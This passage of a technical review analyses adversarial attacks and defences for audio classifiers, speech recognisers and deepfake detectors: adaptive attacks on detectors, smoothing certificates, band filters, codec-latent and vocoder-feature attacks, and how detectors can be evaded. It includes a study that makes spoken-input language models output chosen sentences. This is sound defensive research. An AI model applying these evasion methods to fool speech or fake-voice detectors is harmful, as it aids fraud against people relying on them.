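The network trained only on Carlini-Wagner examples, but the masked attack is barely new to it because that attack's first stage is Carlini-Wagner. The last three rows are a better test of how the network handles new attacks. They are also more relevant to classifiers because these attacks are untargeted, like most attacks used to test classifiers. WaveGuard was also worse at detecting an untargeted attack. The genetic attack changed only 18% to 44% of the words, which may be why it was so hard to detect. The averages also hide large differences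 between recognisers, with the network's AUC against PGD ranging from 0.50 to 0.96.

Temporal dependency scored higher against Kenansville here than in the earlier test, where it scored 0.527. Pizarro's version of the attack was very loud, at an SNR of about 7 dB, which may explain the difference.

The study also reports accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and clean recordings, with thresholds chosen to give a 1% false-alarm rate. If the detectors met that target, the one-score version caught about 84% of the targeted attacks but only 40% of the untargeted ones. A vote among five scores caught about 48% of the untargeted attacks, and temporal dependency caught about 28%.

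To test DistriBlock against an attacker who knows about it, Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty to the attack for any distance between the recording's score and the average clean score. Detection accuracy fell to between 35% and 90%, depending on the recogniser and the detector, and the one-score version averaged 45%, no better than guessing. But the attacked recordings were much noisier, with an average SNR between 5 and 18 dB, compared with 31 to 54 dB for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

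The team argue that this noise makes the attack detectable. They filtered each recording, compared the transcripts from before and after, and detected the adaptive attacks with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%. But they did not design those attacks to survive the filter, and WaveGuard's similar check failed once the attacker accounted for it. The adaptive attack may also have been noisier than necessary, because it was designed to reach the average clean score when any score on the right side of the threshold would have been enough.

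An ordinary classifier gives one set of probabilities for a whole clip, so a version of DistriBlock for classifiers would have much less output to analyse. An attacker can also control the classifier's confidence directly by raising the margin κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### How randomised smoothing gives a guarantee

Certified smoothing, usually called randomised smoothing, takes a vote over many copies of the recording, each with fresh Gaussian noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the classifier gives the top label with probability p, above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

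$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

To see why, consider only the direction of the perturbation δ. Adding δ to the recording shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. The shift does most harm if the classifier gives the top label on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ and a different label on the other. In this worst case, a share p of the copies starts on the right side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. After the shift, the share still on the right side is

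$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above one half until the length of δ reaches R. Any other classifier with the same p loses no more votes than this. Nothing in the argument depends on how the attacker found δ, so the guarantee covers PGD, query attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker has all the weights.

The guarantee is that the label won't change, but the label can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every clip "dog" has a perfect certificate. The useful score is certified accuracy, the share of clips that the system labels correctly with a radius of at least some stated size.

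### How small the guaranteed radius is

With σ at 0.01 and p at 0.9, R is about 0.0128. A one-second clip with 16,000 samples and an RMS of 0.05 has an L2 norm of 6.3, so the guarantee covers any perturbation with an SNR above about 54 dB. If the attacker changes every sample by the same amount, the guarantee holds only up to about 0.0001 per sample, or roughly three steps of 16-bit audio. The L-infinity budget in most of the tests above is twenty times this per-sample limit.

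The defender can increase the radius by adding more noise.

| σ | Added noise, relative to the recording | R at p = 0.9 | Covered SNR | Covered change to every sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 dB quieter | 0.013 | Above 54 dB | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | Equally loud | 0.064 | Above 40 dB | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 12 dB louder | 0.256 | Above 28 dB | 0.002 |

To cover the usual budget of 0.002, the classifier would have to predict the right label 90% of the time under noise with four times the recording's amplitude. For one-second clips at this p, the covered perturbation has about 1% of the amplitude of the added noise at any σ. This percentage is smaller for longer clips, because the same R is spread over more samples. For a four-second clip with σ at 0.01, the covered perturbation has an SNR above 60 dB.

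The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 3.2σ, roughly double for a hundred times the computation.

Many ordinary changes to a recording that a listener would hardly notice are far larger than R. At σ = 0.01, delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample (a sixteenth of a millisecond) changes the waveform by about 190 times the radius. Raising the volume by 10% changes it by about 50 times the radius, and rebuilding the voice in a vocoder with unrelated phases changes it by about 700 times. A smoothed classifier may still classify delayed, filtered or resynthesised speech correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

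### Smoothing on speech and speakers

A speech recogniser has too many possible outputs for a simple vote. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, note that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically give 100 different transcripts. They instead use ROVER, an older method for combining several recognisers, which aligns the transcripts and votes on each word. They used 16 copies and briefly retrained one recogniser on noisy speech. With σ at 0.01, it got 9% of words wrong on clean recordings, about the same as the original recogniser without added noise.

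They then tried to make the model output chosen sentences, using a Carlini-Wagner attack that averaged its gradients over 16 draws of the noise. The attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the table gives the SNR it needed.

| Defence | Word error rate, no attack | SNR of the successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.01, retrained | 11% | 14 dB |
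| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, retrained | 14% | 8 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, not retrained | 31% | 5 dB |

Smoothing with σ = 0.01 made the attack clearly audible, because the perturbation needed about four times the amplitude that worked on the undefended recogniser. This measurement doesn't guarantee that smaller perturbations will fail. At p = 0.9, a certificate with the same σ would cover only perturbations above 54 dB, which have at most a hundredth of the amplitude of those that succeeded at 14 dB. A better attack might succeed at an amplitude between these two levels.

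Olivier and Raj also prove a version of the guarantee for transcripts. If the noisy recogniser stays within a given word error rate of some sentence with probability p, it stays within that rate more than half the time for any perturbation smaller than R. They found this impractical to compute because a useful certificate takes thousands of runs of a large recogniser for each sentence.

For speaker identification, Joshi and colleagues measured how much noise the defence needs. With a classifier that had not been retrained on noise, adding noise with σ = 0.01 kept accuracy at 99% against BIM at an attack budget of 0.001, but accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 0.01. Raising σ to 0.1 gave 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and 2.5% at 0.1. The noise therefore had to be about ten times the attack's budget. In one case, the noise also did harm. Under FGSM at a very loud budget of 0.1, adding noise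 with σ = 0.2 lowered a retrained classifier's accuracy from 95% to 64%, perhaps because the added noise and the attack together drowned out the voice.

These results have no certificates, because the team classified only one noisy copy of each recording and took no vote. A vote could hardly have certified their best result, 98% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 with σ = 0.2. Over one second, a perturbation within that budget can have an L2 norm of 1.26, or 6.3σ. To certify the result, the defender would have to show that the classifier mislabels fewer than one noisy copy in seven billion, which would mean running tens of billions of copies. The 98% therefore depends on how well the attack searched, and it apparently ran for only seven iterations.

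## Attacks that do more than add noise

Three attacks published in 2026 change a recording without adding hiss, as a microphone with weak treble, a codec or a voice synthesiser does. One raises or lowers the gain of each frequency band, another shifts the internal code of an audio codec, and the third rebuilds speech from altered features. All three can change the waveform by much more than the budgets in the earlier tests allow, so neither training within such a budget nor a certificate for small added signals covers them.

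### One gain per frequency band

The filter attack of Dettmer and colleagues multiplies each mel band by a single number that stays constant for the whole clip. A one-second spectrogram with 128 bands has 12,800 cells, but the attacker sets only 128 gains. All gains start at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged, and each step updates the gain of band i by

$$h_i^{t} = \mathrm{clip}_{[1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon]}\Big(h_i^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{t-1}}\Big), \qquad x_{ij}^{t} = h_i^{t}\,x_{ij}$$

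where j counts the time frames, x is the original mel spectrogram and α is the step size. This is PGD with one change: the attacker adds up the gradient over time before taking its sign, because a gain has to suit every frame at once.

If the band values measure power, each band changes by less than half a decibel at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, a band can lose up to 3 dB or gain up to 1.8 dB, and at ε = 1 it can be removed entirely or gain up to 3 dB.

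The published update sums the gradients of a band's cells without multiplying each one by the cell's value, as the chain rule requires for the derivative with respect to a gain. Suppose a band has the values 1.0 and 0.1 in two frames, with gradients of 0.2 and −0.5. The plain sum is −0.3, so the attack lowers the gain. The correct sum is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so raising the gain would have increased the loss. The published attack may therefore be weaker than a filter attack could be.

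The results at the largest budget also suggest that the search was imperfect. At ε = 1 the attacker can set every gain to zero, which makes all clips identical and leaves the classifier guessing, but neither PGD nor random search found that filter reliably. Dettmer's team suggest that this is because the loss shows no trend that would guide a search towards it.

The attack still did a lot of damage. The team tested PaSST, a spectrogram transformer, and CNN14, a convolutional network, on the environmental sounds of ESC-50, the spoken words of Speech Commands and the 305,979 instrument notes of NSynth. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, even at small ε, although training had included random volume changes and spectrogram masking. PGD beat random search at the same ε in every case except CNN14 on NSynth, where the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison matters because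 a real microphone or room also applies a filter, but not one chosen to do the most damage.

For each dataset, the team trained ten PaSST models on filter attacks, with ε from 0.1 to 1.0, and all of them withstood these attacks better than the baseline did. Each model got worse once the test ε exceeded its training ε. Training at larger ε values somewhat reduced clean accuracy, and on the bigger datasets it took up to ten times as long as ordinary training.

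But Dettmer's team tested those models with the same attack used in training. The team did not attack them with added noise, or run the filter attack on a model trained against added noise, so the experiment does not show whether training against either attack protects against the other.

Subtracting each band's average over the clip might defend against this attack with much less computation. Because the front end takes a logarithm, multiplying a band by a constant gain adds the same constant to every cell in that band's row, and subtracting the average would remove it almost completely. Speech engineers have long used this method to cancel differences between microphones. It would also discard the overall tone of the clip, which may help to identify steady sounds such as rain. An attacker could evade this defence with a filter that changes over time.

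### Filters that reach the waveform

O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) had used such a filter five years earlier to attack a speaker verifier, in *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering*. The filter had 128 gains for each of 63 short frames, or 8,064 numbers for a four-second clip of 64,000 samples. They optimised it to survive playback through a loudspeaker and compared it with an attack that hides added noise under louder sounds.

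| | Masked noise | Time-varying filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success, loudspeaker 1 m away | 92.5% | 100% |
| Success, loudspeaker 3.5 m away | 90% | 90% |
| Average largest change to a sample | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Average L2 norm of the change | 1.97 | 6.59 |
| Judged closer to the original | 34% of trials | 66% of trials |

The filtered clips were more than three times as far from the originals in L2 norm, or about 10 dB lower in SNR, and listeners still preferred them two to one. A tester who had matched the attacks by L2 norm would have cut the filter attack to a third of its strength and probably concluded that the verifier resisted it.

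Fixed filters can also disguise synthetic speech. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) computed one filter for each speech synthesiser, intended to make a detector accept that synthesiser's output as genuine. The filter does not have to be recomputed for new sentences and works wherever they start. The paper tested two raw-waveform detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, and a third built on wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. The table gives equal error rates for the most damaging filter length in each case.

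| Detector | No filter | Filter computed on this detector | Filter computed on another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 2.4% |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1.0% | 12.3% | 3.6% |

The wav2vec detector seems to resist filters computed on other models, but a filter computed on it directly raised its error twelvefold. Instead of raising AASIST's error, filters computed on the wav2vec detector lowered it to between 0.04% and 0.23%, presumably because they left artificial traces that AASIST detected.

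The RawNet2 results show a fault in the search for filters. With 2,049 coefficients, a filter computed on AASIST gave RawNet2 an error of 23.9%, while one computed on RawNet2 gave 16.2%. A direct attack should do at least as well as one transferred from another model, so the direct results understate the weakness. Long filters also add audible reverberation, and at some point the speech no longer passes as the target speaker's voice.

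### Detectors that had not trained on filters

A public contest has since tested whether detectors withstand filters they were not trained on. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports on fake-speech detectors from 53 teams. None of the 16 attacks in the evaluation set appeared in the training data, and seven used adversarial filters. Some of these seven used Malafide, and others used Malacopula, a non-linear filter aimed at speaker verifiers. *Malacopula* (2024) reports that this filter lowers speech quality and that AASIST can detect it under controlled conditions.

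The contest included some synthesisers both with and without a filter, so comparing the two versions isolates the filter's effect. Among teams restricted to the official training data, adding Malafide to one text-to-speech system substantially raised the detection cost, a weighted sum of missed fakes and rejected genuine speech. Malacopula did less harm, as expected of a filter built to fool a different kind of system, and the best team's detection cost even fell on two of the attacks that used it. Among teams that could use large pretrained speech models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered fakes was much smaller, though the filtered ones were generally still harder to detect.

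Detectors built after the contest vary in how well they handle adversarial attacks. The one in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) has an equal error rate of 5.0% on one of these attacks and 3.6% overall, but its worst result, 7.7%, is on a speech synthesiser with no filter. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) lists six adversarial attacks among those that its system still confuses with genuine speech. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) describes a detector that detects both kinds of filter at least 99.9% of the time.

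So large pretrained models seem to hold up against these filters. However, the organisers made the filters before the teams submitted their detectors, so nobody computed a filter on the detector under test. In the Malafide study, the wav2vec detector's error was 3.6% when the filter was computed on a different detector, but rose to 12.3% when it was computed on the wav2vec detector itself.

### Shifting a codec's latent code

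A neural audio codec compresses sound with one network, the encoder, and restores it with another, the decoder. Between them lies the latent code, a grid of numbers that describes the clip. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, train a third network, the generator G, to shift that code so that the decoded sound fools a classifier:

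$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = D\big(\mathrm{clip}_{[-5,5]}(z + \delta_z)\big), \qquad \delta_z = \mathrm{clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(G(z + e_t) + \alpha z\big), \qquad z = E(x)$$

E and D are the fixed encoder and decoder, e_t represents the label or speaker the attacker wants, and α is a learned weight. The attacker trains G with gradients from the classifier, passed back through a differentiable front end and the decoder. The training loss includes a Carlini-Wagner margin and a penalty on the size of the shift. After training, one pass through the networks makes an adversarial clip in under 7 milliseconds, so an attacker could use the attack on live audio.

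The table gives the share of clips on which each attack succeeded. The last column covers attacks that had to produce a chosen label or speaker.

| Task | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Codec latent | Codec latent, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 46% | 78% | 97% | 78% |
| City sounds | 50% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Acoustic scenes | 92% | 99.8% | 100% | 94% |
| Speaker verification | 99.6% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.8% |

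The codec attack's advantage over PGD on spoken words and city sounds is probably an artefact of how PGD was run. Each of PGD's ten steps was as large as the whole budget of 0.01, which left little room for fine adjustments. It left the Audio Spectrogram Transformer with 54% accuracy on spoken words. In the AudioPure experiments, ten steps with a fifth of that budget cut an undefended spoken-digit classifier's accuracy to 3%. The Carlini-Wagner attack was also limited, to 50 iterations at a single, untuned setting. Two rival generators, which produce added noise in a single pass, give a fairer comparison. One of them succeeded on 94% of spoken words, against 97% for the codec attack. When the attack had to make the classifier output a chosen word, that generator succeeded 94% of the time, against 78% for the codec attack.

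The attack strengths aren't comparable either, because a shift of 2 in the latent code has no equivalent in waveform units, and Bhattacharya and colleagues report no SNR, speech-quality score or listening test. With enough freedom, a generator could turn a recording of "stop" into something that sounds like "go", and the classifier would then be right to label it "go". The paper also gives no accuracy for clips that pass through the codec without any shift, so it is unclear how many errors the codec alone causes.

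They didn't test any defences and left that to later work. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary classifiers fail under this attack, as they do under most, but not whether a defence built for added noise would help.

### Compression against codec-latent attacks

A test on a different kind of model did include a defence. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that take spoken input, trying to make them output a chosen sentence. They optimised one perturbation in the latent code of EnCodec, a neural codec, and another on the waveform, both at an SNR of about 6 dB. To prepare both attacks for compression, they passed the sound through the Opus codec at a random bit rate during part of the search. They then compressed the finished clips, made from 50 recordings, as the defence and counted how often the exact target appeared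 in the output.

| Compression | Codec latent | Waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kbit/s | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 192 kbit/s | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kbit/s | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 192 kbit/s | 90% | 22% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 kbit/s | 2% | 0% |

Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to frequency. The latent attack puts 88% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, where codecs allocate most of their bits, while the waveform attack puts 70% there. Random shifts of the latent code put 92% to 93% of their energy in the same range, so the low-frequency bias comes from the decoder and not from the search.

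The explanation is plausible but may not account for the whole gap. If compression were erasing the waveform attack, the attack should succeed much more often at high bit rates, where the codec discards less. Its success rate on Opus rose only from 24% to 26% as the bit rate tripled, so the waveform search may have been working poorly even before compression.

The experiment shows that MP3 and Opus don't reliably remove codec-latent perturbations, at least loud ones. AAC stopped both the waveform and the latent attack on this model, but on another model the latent attack still succeeded 54% to 66% of the time after AAC. The choice of attack matters when testing a compression defence, because a waveform attack alone would have made MP3 look three or four times as effective as it was.

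### Speech rebuilt from altered features

The most direct test of noise-based defences against an attack of another kind comes from speech recognition. Liao and colleagues pass a recording through WavLM, a pretrained speech network, which turns it into a sequence of features that describe how it sounds. They shift the features and synthesise a new waveform with a vocoder V:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|E(x)\|_2} \le 0.1$$

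E is WavLM, and the norms run over all features and frames. The attack takes 50 gradient steps to make the correct transcript less likely. A penalty discourages frame-to-frame jitter in the features and extra energy above 6,000 Hz, both of which produce audible artefacts.

The team computed every attack on one undefended recogniser, Whisper-small, and then ran the same files through defended versions of it. The defences included adversarial training with the usual cross-entropy loss, a low-pass filter, input cleaning with WaveGuard, diffusion cleaning with AudioPure, and a voting scheme. The table gives word error rates in per cent on 999 English recordings from LibriSpeech.

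| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 | 6.45 | 6.76 | 6.17 | 4.80 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 16.28 | 15.47 | 8.38 | 45.62 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65 | 16.20 | 39.24 | 32.25 | 27.33 | 76.11 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29 | 42.04 | 55.36 | 42.38 | 78.34 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52 | 6.11 | 7.52 | 7.62 | 6.80 | 79.52 |
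| SlothSpeech | 39.50 | 9.38 | 14.88 | 14.98 | 8.70 | 28.47 |
| Feature attack | 75.43 | 71.26 | 68.39 | 57.03 | 70.86 | 78.60 |

MI-FGSM is iterated FGSM with momentum, and VMI-FGSM also averages gradients from nearby points, which helps an attack transfer to other models. Muting Whisper puts the same short sound in front of every recording to make the recogniser output nothing. SlothSpeech is designed to make the output very long.

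The next table gives the damage removed for three of the attacks, with the added errors used to calculate it.

| Attack | Added errors, undefended | Added errors, adversarial training | Damage removed | Added errors, AudioPure | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 61.06 − 4.75 = 56.31 | 8.69 − 5.72 = 2.97 | 95% | 8.38 − 6.17 = 2.21 | 96% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 − 4.75 = 74.09 | 30.29 − 5.72 = 24.57 | 67% | 42.38 − 6.17 = 36.21 | 51% |
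| Feature attack | 75.43 − 4.75 = 70.68 | 71.26 − 5.72 = 65.54 | 7% | 70.86 − 6.17 = 64.69 | 8% |

Adversarial training, for example, removed about 95% of the damage from PGD (1 − 2.97/56.31). Three other forms of adversarial training removed 8% to 13% of the damage from the feature attack.

At least in speech recognition, AudioPure's denoiser does little to stop a perturbation that a vocoder has turned into speech, which AudioPure's own tests had not settled.

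Of the five defences, WaveGuard did best against the feature attack, but it removed only 29% of the damage. It did little better against VMI-FGSM, removing 34%. It seems to be weaker than the other defences against added noise, but it also happens to disturb the resynthesised speech a little.

### What the low waveform scores prove

There is good evidence that adversarial training fails against resynthesis, but weaker evidence that it protects against added noise. The resynthesis attack caused a word error rate of 71% even though the attacker had no access to the defended recogniser. An attacker with access could do at least as well, so 71% is a lower bound on the error rate such attacks can cause.

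The first half does not follow from this table. PGD's 8.69% is the error from perturbations computed on a different model. The damage-removed figure is meant for attacks recomputed on the defended system, so here it measures only how badly old perturbations carry over. The drop from 95% for PGD to 67% for VMI-FGSM shows the problem, since both attacks add noise to the waveform and differ mainly in how they search for that noise. Chen and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier tests of speaker-recognition defences.

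A direct attack could close the gap entirely. If PGD computed on the adversarially trained recogniser raised its word error rate to 60%, the increase would be 54.28 percentage points. The damage removed would be 1 − 54.28/56.31, or about 4%, which is less than for the feature attack. Nobody has published that number for these models. Speaker identifiers trained on PGD kept about half their recordings correct under direct PGD, so the defence is unlikely to fail completely if the training was sound, but the damage removed is probably well below 95%.

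The table shows only that, among files made without access to the defence, resynthesised speech gets past adversarial training and AudioPure far more often than added noise does.

### Were the attacks equally strong?

Liao's team matched the attacks by automatic quality scores, with a cut-off of 2.5 out of 5 on each predictor. For each attack, they kept the passing setting that did the most damage to the undefended model. The chosen settings scored as follows.

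| Recording | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| PGD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| VMI-FGSM | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| Feature attack | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 |

By these measures, the feature attack changed the sound less than the waveform attacks did, but it did more damage to the defended models. The waveform attacks had the looser limit in practice, so the comparison does not obviously favour the feature attack. The predictors might favour it, however, because they rate how natural speech sounds, and vocoders are designed to produce natural speech.

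PGD could also have been stronger, because its best budget, 0.02, was the largest the team tried and left all three quality scores well above the cut-off. VMI-FGSM used nearly all of its allowance, so its 67% is a better guide than PGD's 95% to what added noise can do at this quality.

Another possible explanation is that the recogniser handles all vocoded speech badly. The team ruled this out for the undefended model by running the procedure without the attack loss, which gave a word error rate of 6.6%. Resynthesis therefore accounts for about 2 of the 71 points that the attack adds. They didn't report the same control for the defended models. Resynthesis would have to hurt those models far more to explain an error of 71%, but this would be easy to check.

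The perturbation also affects recognisers other than Whisper-small. Whisper-large had an error of 53% on the same files, and two recognisers with a different design had errors of about 40% and 42%. In a small test with 100 sentences from three speakers, the team played attacked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on a phone. The error was 78%, compared with 7% for ordinary speech treated the same way.

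### Oddities in the Chinese results

Liao's team repeated the experiment on AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, counting wrong characters instead of words. The feature attack again remained effective, with error rates between 65% and 75% under every defence. But some of the figures in this table are hard to believe.

With AudioPure, the error without any attack was 27.67%, while it was 26.71% under PGD, 20.24% under SlothSpeech and 5.96% under Muting Whisper. An attack should not make a recogniser five times as accurate. If 27.67% is right, AudioPure removed 36% of the feature attack's damage:

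$$1 - \frac{69.92 - 27.67}{72.25 - 6.29} \approx 0.36$$

If the true error without an attack was closer to 6%, as the Muting Whisper result suggests, AudioPure removed about 3%. The low-pass filter and WaveGuard columns have the same problem on a smaller scale.

For VMI-FGSM, the Chinese error rate is 1.032 times the English one in seven of the nine columns, to within a hundredth of a point. Under adversarial training, for instance, the rate is 30.29 in English and 31.26 in Chinese. Separate experiments in two languages are unlikely to produce this pattern, so at least one of the two rows probably contains a mistake. Until someone explains it, the 67% and 51% for VMI-FGSM are less reliable than the other figures. The low scores against the feature attack don't depend on the VMI-FGSM results.

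### Training on these attacks

Researchers seem to have trained a defence against only one of the three 2026 attacks, the filters. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to Liao's study or trained a recogniser or classifier on feature-vocoder examples. Roh's team list adversarial training on codec-latent perturbations as future work.

One likely reason is computing time. The feature attack takes about ten seconds per recording on one graphics card, so a single pass over 30,000 training recordings would take about 83 hours, and adversarial training needs many passes. Using 10 steps instead of 50 would cut each pass to roughly 17 hours but weaken the search.

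A generator like the one Bhattacharya's team built could make 30,000 adversarial clips in under four minutes. However, it learns to fool one fixed classifier, and adversarial training keeps changing the classifier, so the trainer would have to keep updating the generator too. The classifier could then learn to resist the clips that generator makes without becoming any harder to fool by searching the latent code directly. Training with single FGSM steps failed on speaker identifiers in much the same way, so a test of a classifier trained with a generator should include an attack that optimises the latent code separately for each clip.

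## Deepfake detectors retrained on one manipulation and tested on others

Most of the experiments so far pair one kind of training with a handful of test attacks. A published grid from research on audio deepfake detection is more complete, pairing each of 17 training manipulations with the same 17 at test time. These manipulations are ordinary changes to a recording, such as echo or a shift in pitch, not perturbations computed against the detector, but the grid shows in detail which gains from training on one manipulation carry over to others.

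### Two meanings of "unseen attack"

Deepfake detection grew out of protecting speaker verification systems, where a fake voice is itself the attack. Papers in this field therefore often use "unseen attack" to mean speech from a synthesiser that was not in the training data. Elsewhere in this reference, the term means a way of altering the input that was not used in building the defence, and a detector can do well against one kind of unseen attack but badly against the other.

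Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, use the first sense. They passed training recordings through a generative model, labelled the copies as fake and added them to the training set. Adding copies made with the codec EnCodec cut the equal error rate on EnCodec fakes from 25% to 7%. Copies made with another codec, DAC, cut it on DAC fakes from 43% to 28% but raised it on a third codec's fakes from 29% to 69%. Copies from a diffusion-based codec lowered it on all seven codecs in the test, from an average of 37% to 27%. Training on one generator can therefore help mainly with similar ones, but these results don't measure the effect of perturbations added after synthesis.

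### Seventeen ordinary manipulations

*DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) took 200 real and 200 fake recordings from each of two datasets, ASVspoof 2019 and the multilingual MLAAD. They made 17 altered versions of each recording and used half the material for testing. The manipulations include background music, filters, MP3 compression, pitch shifts of up to five semitones and inserted silence. Some are very audible. The Gaussian noise, for example, has a standard deviation of up to 0.2, which is 12 dB louder than a recording with an RMS of 0.05.

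The team first tested six open-source detectors and three commercial ones without retraining them. Time stretching, which changes the speed of speech, made the detectors call real recordings fake. The three commercial systems accepted as real only 14%, 25% and 3% of stretched real recordings from ASVspoof 2019. A high-pass filter did more to disguise fakes, and one commercial system that caught 94% of unaltered MLAAD fakes caught only 13% after filtering.

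Changes in speed and pitch still reduce the accuracy of newer detectors. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* reports that two leading open-source detectors had 68% and 70% accuracy under time stretching, and 73% and 74% under pitch shifting. Both had 99% accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### Reading the retraining table

For the retraining experiment, Müller and colleagues used a detector built on wav2vec 2.0. They trained it without manipulated recordings, then with each manipulation separately, and then with all 17. The table below shows part of their results for ASVspoof 2019. The first row gives accuracy, and the other rows give the change from that figure in percentage points.

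| Added to training | Time stretch | Pitch shift | Autotune | Gaussian noise | Amplitude modulation | Echo | Reverb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% | 55.0% | 66.7% | 74.7% | 82.2% | 59.9% | 99.2% |
| Time stretch | +33.7 | +24.1 | −0.7 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +6.0 | +0.1 |
| Pitch shift | +29.1 | +23.1 | +0.4 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +21.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
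| Amplitude modulation | 0.0 | +0.2 | −3.0 | +8.1 | +14.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Echo | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +1.4 | +32.6 | −0.4 |
| All 17 | +33.0 | +25.2 | +28.9 | +21.4 | +15.1 | +33.7 | −0.8 |

Each figure is an average of five training runs, but the study gives no standard deviations. With 200 test recordings per manipulation, one percentage point is two recordings, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

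Training on either time stretching or pitch shifting protects against the other. Training on time stretching removed 55% of the damage from pitch shifting, slightly more than training on pitch shifting itself did (52%). Training on amplitude modulation, which makes the volume rise and fall a few times a second, removed 32% of the damage from Gaussian noise, but training on Gaussian noise removed only 4% of the damage from amplitude modulation.

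The reverb column can't show whether retraining on one manipulation helps with another. Without retraining, the detector was 99.4% accurate on unaltered recordings and 99.2% accurate on recordings with reverb, so retraining could recover very little accuracy. The 0.1-point gain on reverb from retraining on time-stretched recordings is therefore not evidence of poor transfer.

Nine of the manipulations lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, which leaves room for a large gain. For these nine, the full table has 144 results in which the training manipulation differs from the test manipulation. Only six of those results show a gain of more than 10 points. Two are the time and pitch pair, and the other four are against Gaussian noise.

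### What might explain the gains

Müller and colleagues suggest that retraining a detector on time-stretched audio helps it handle pitch-shifted audio because stretching also changes the pitch. But the function they used is designed to keep the pitch constant. Both manipulations come from the audio library librosa, whose pitch shifter first stretches a recording and then resamples it to the original length. The detector may therefore have learned to tolerate traces of the stretching algorithm. This explanation is likelier, though the experiment doesn't test it.

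The autotune results fit this interpretation. Autotune also changes pitch, but it uses separate software, and training on pitch shifts improved accuracy against autotune by only 0.4 points. If the interpretation is right, a detector retrained on librosa's time stretching might gain little against a pitch shifter that works differently.

Training with energy added at random frequencies gained 18.3 points against Gaussian noise, and training with background noise gained 15.5. Both additions fill in parts of the spectrum where speech has little energy, as Gaussian noise does, which plausibly explains both gains.

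Amplitude modulation has no such obvious link to noise, and the 8.1-point gain from retraining on it may not be specific to that manipulation. The median gain against Gaussian noise was 7.5 points across the 16 other manipulations, so perhaps almost any added variety helps a little. Retraining on the same number of extra unaltered recordings would test this.

The repeat on MLAAD supports both interpretations. Training on time stretching or pitch shifting again improved accuracy on the other, with gains of 27 and 28 points. Training on amplitude modulation improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 4.0 points, close to the median gain of 3.8. But adding Gaussian noise to the training set lowered accuracy on autotune by 14 points.

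### More real speech accepted, more fakes missed

The detector also changes in the kind of error it makes, which average accuracy doesn't show. The next table gives the share of ASVspoof 2019 recordings that the detector labelled correctly, separately for real and fake recordings.

| Added to training | Real, stretched | Fake, stretched | Real, pitch-shifted | Fake, pitch-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
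| Nothing | 3% | 100% | 11% | 99% |
| Time stretch | 90% | 80% | 87% | 71% |
| Pitch shift | 89% | 73% | 93% | 64% |
| All 17 | 95% | 74% | 95% | 65% |

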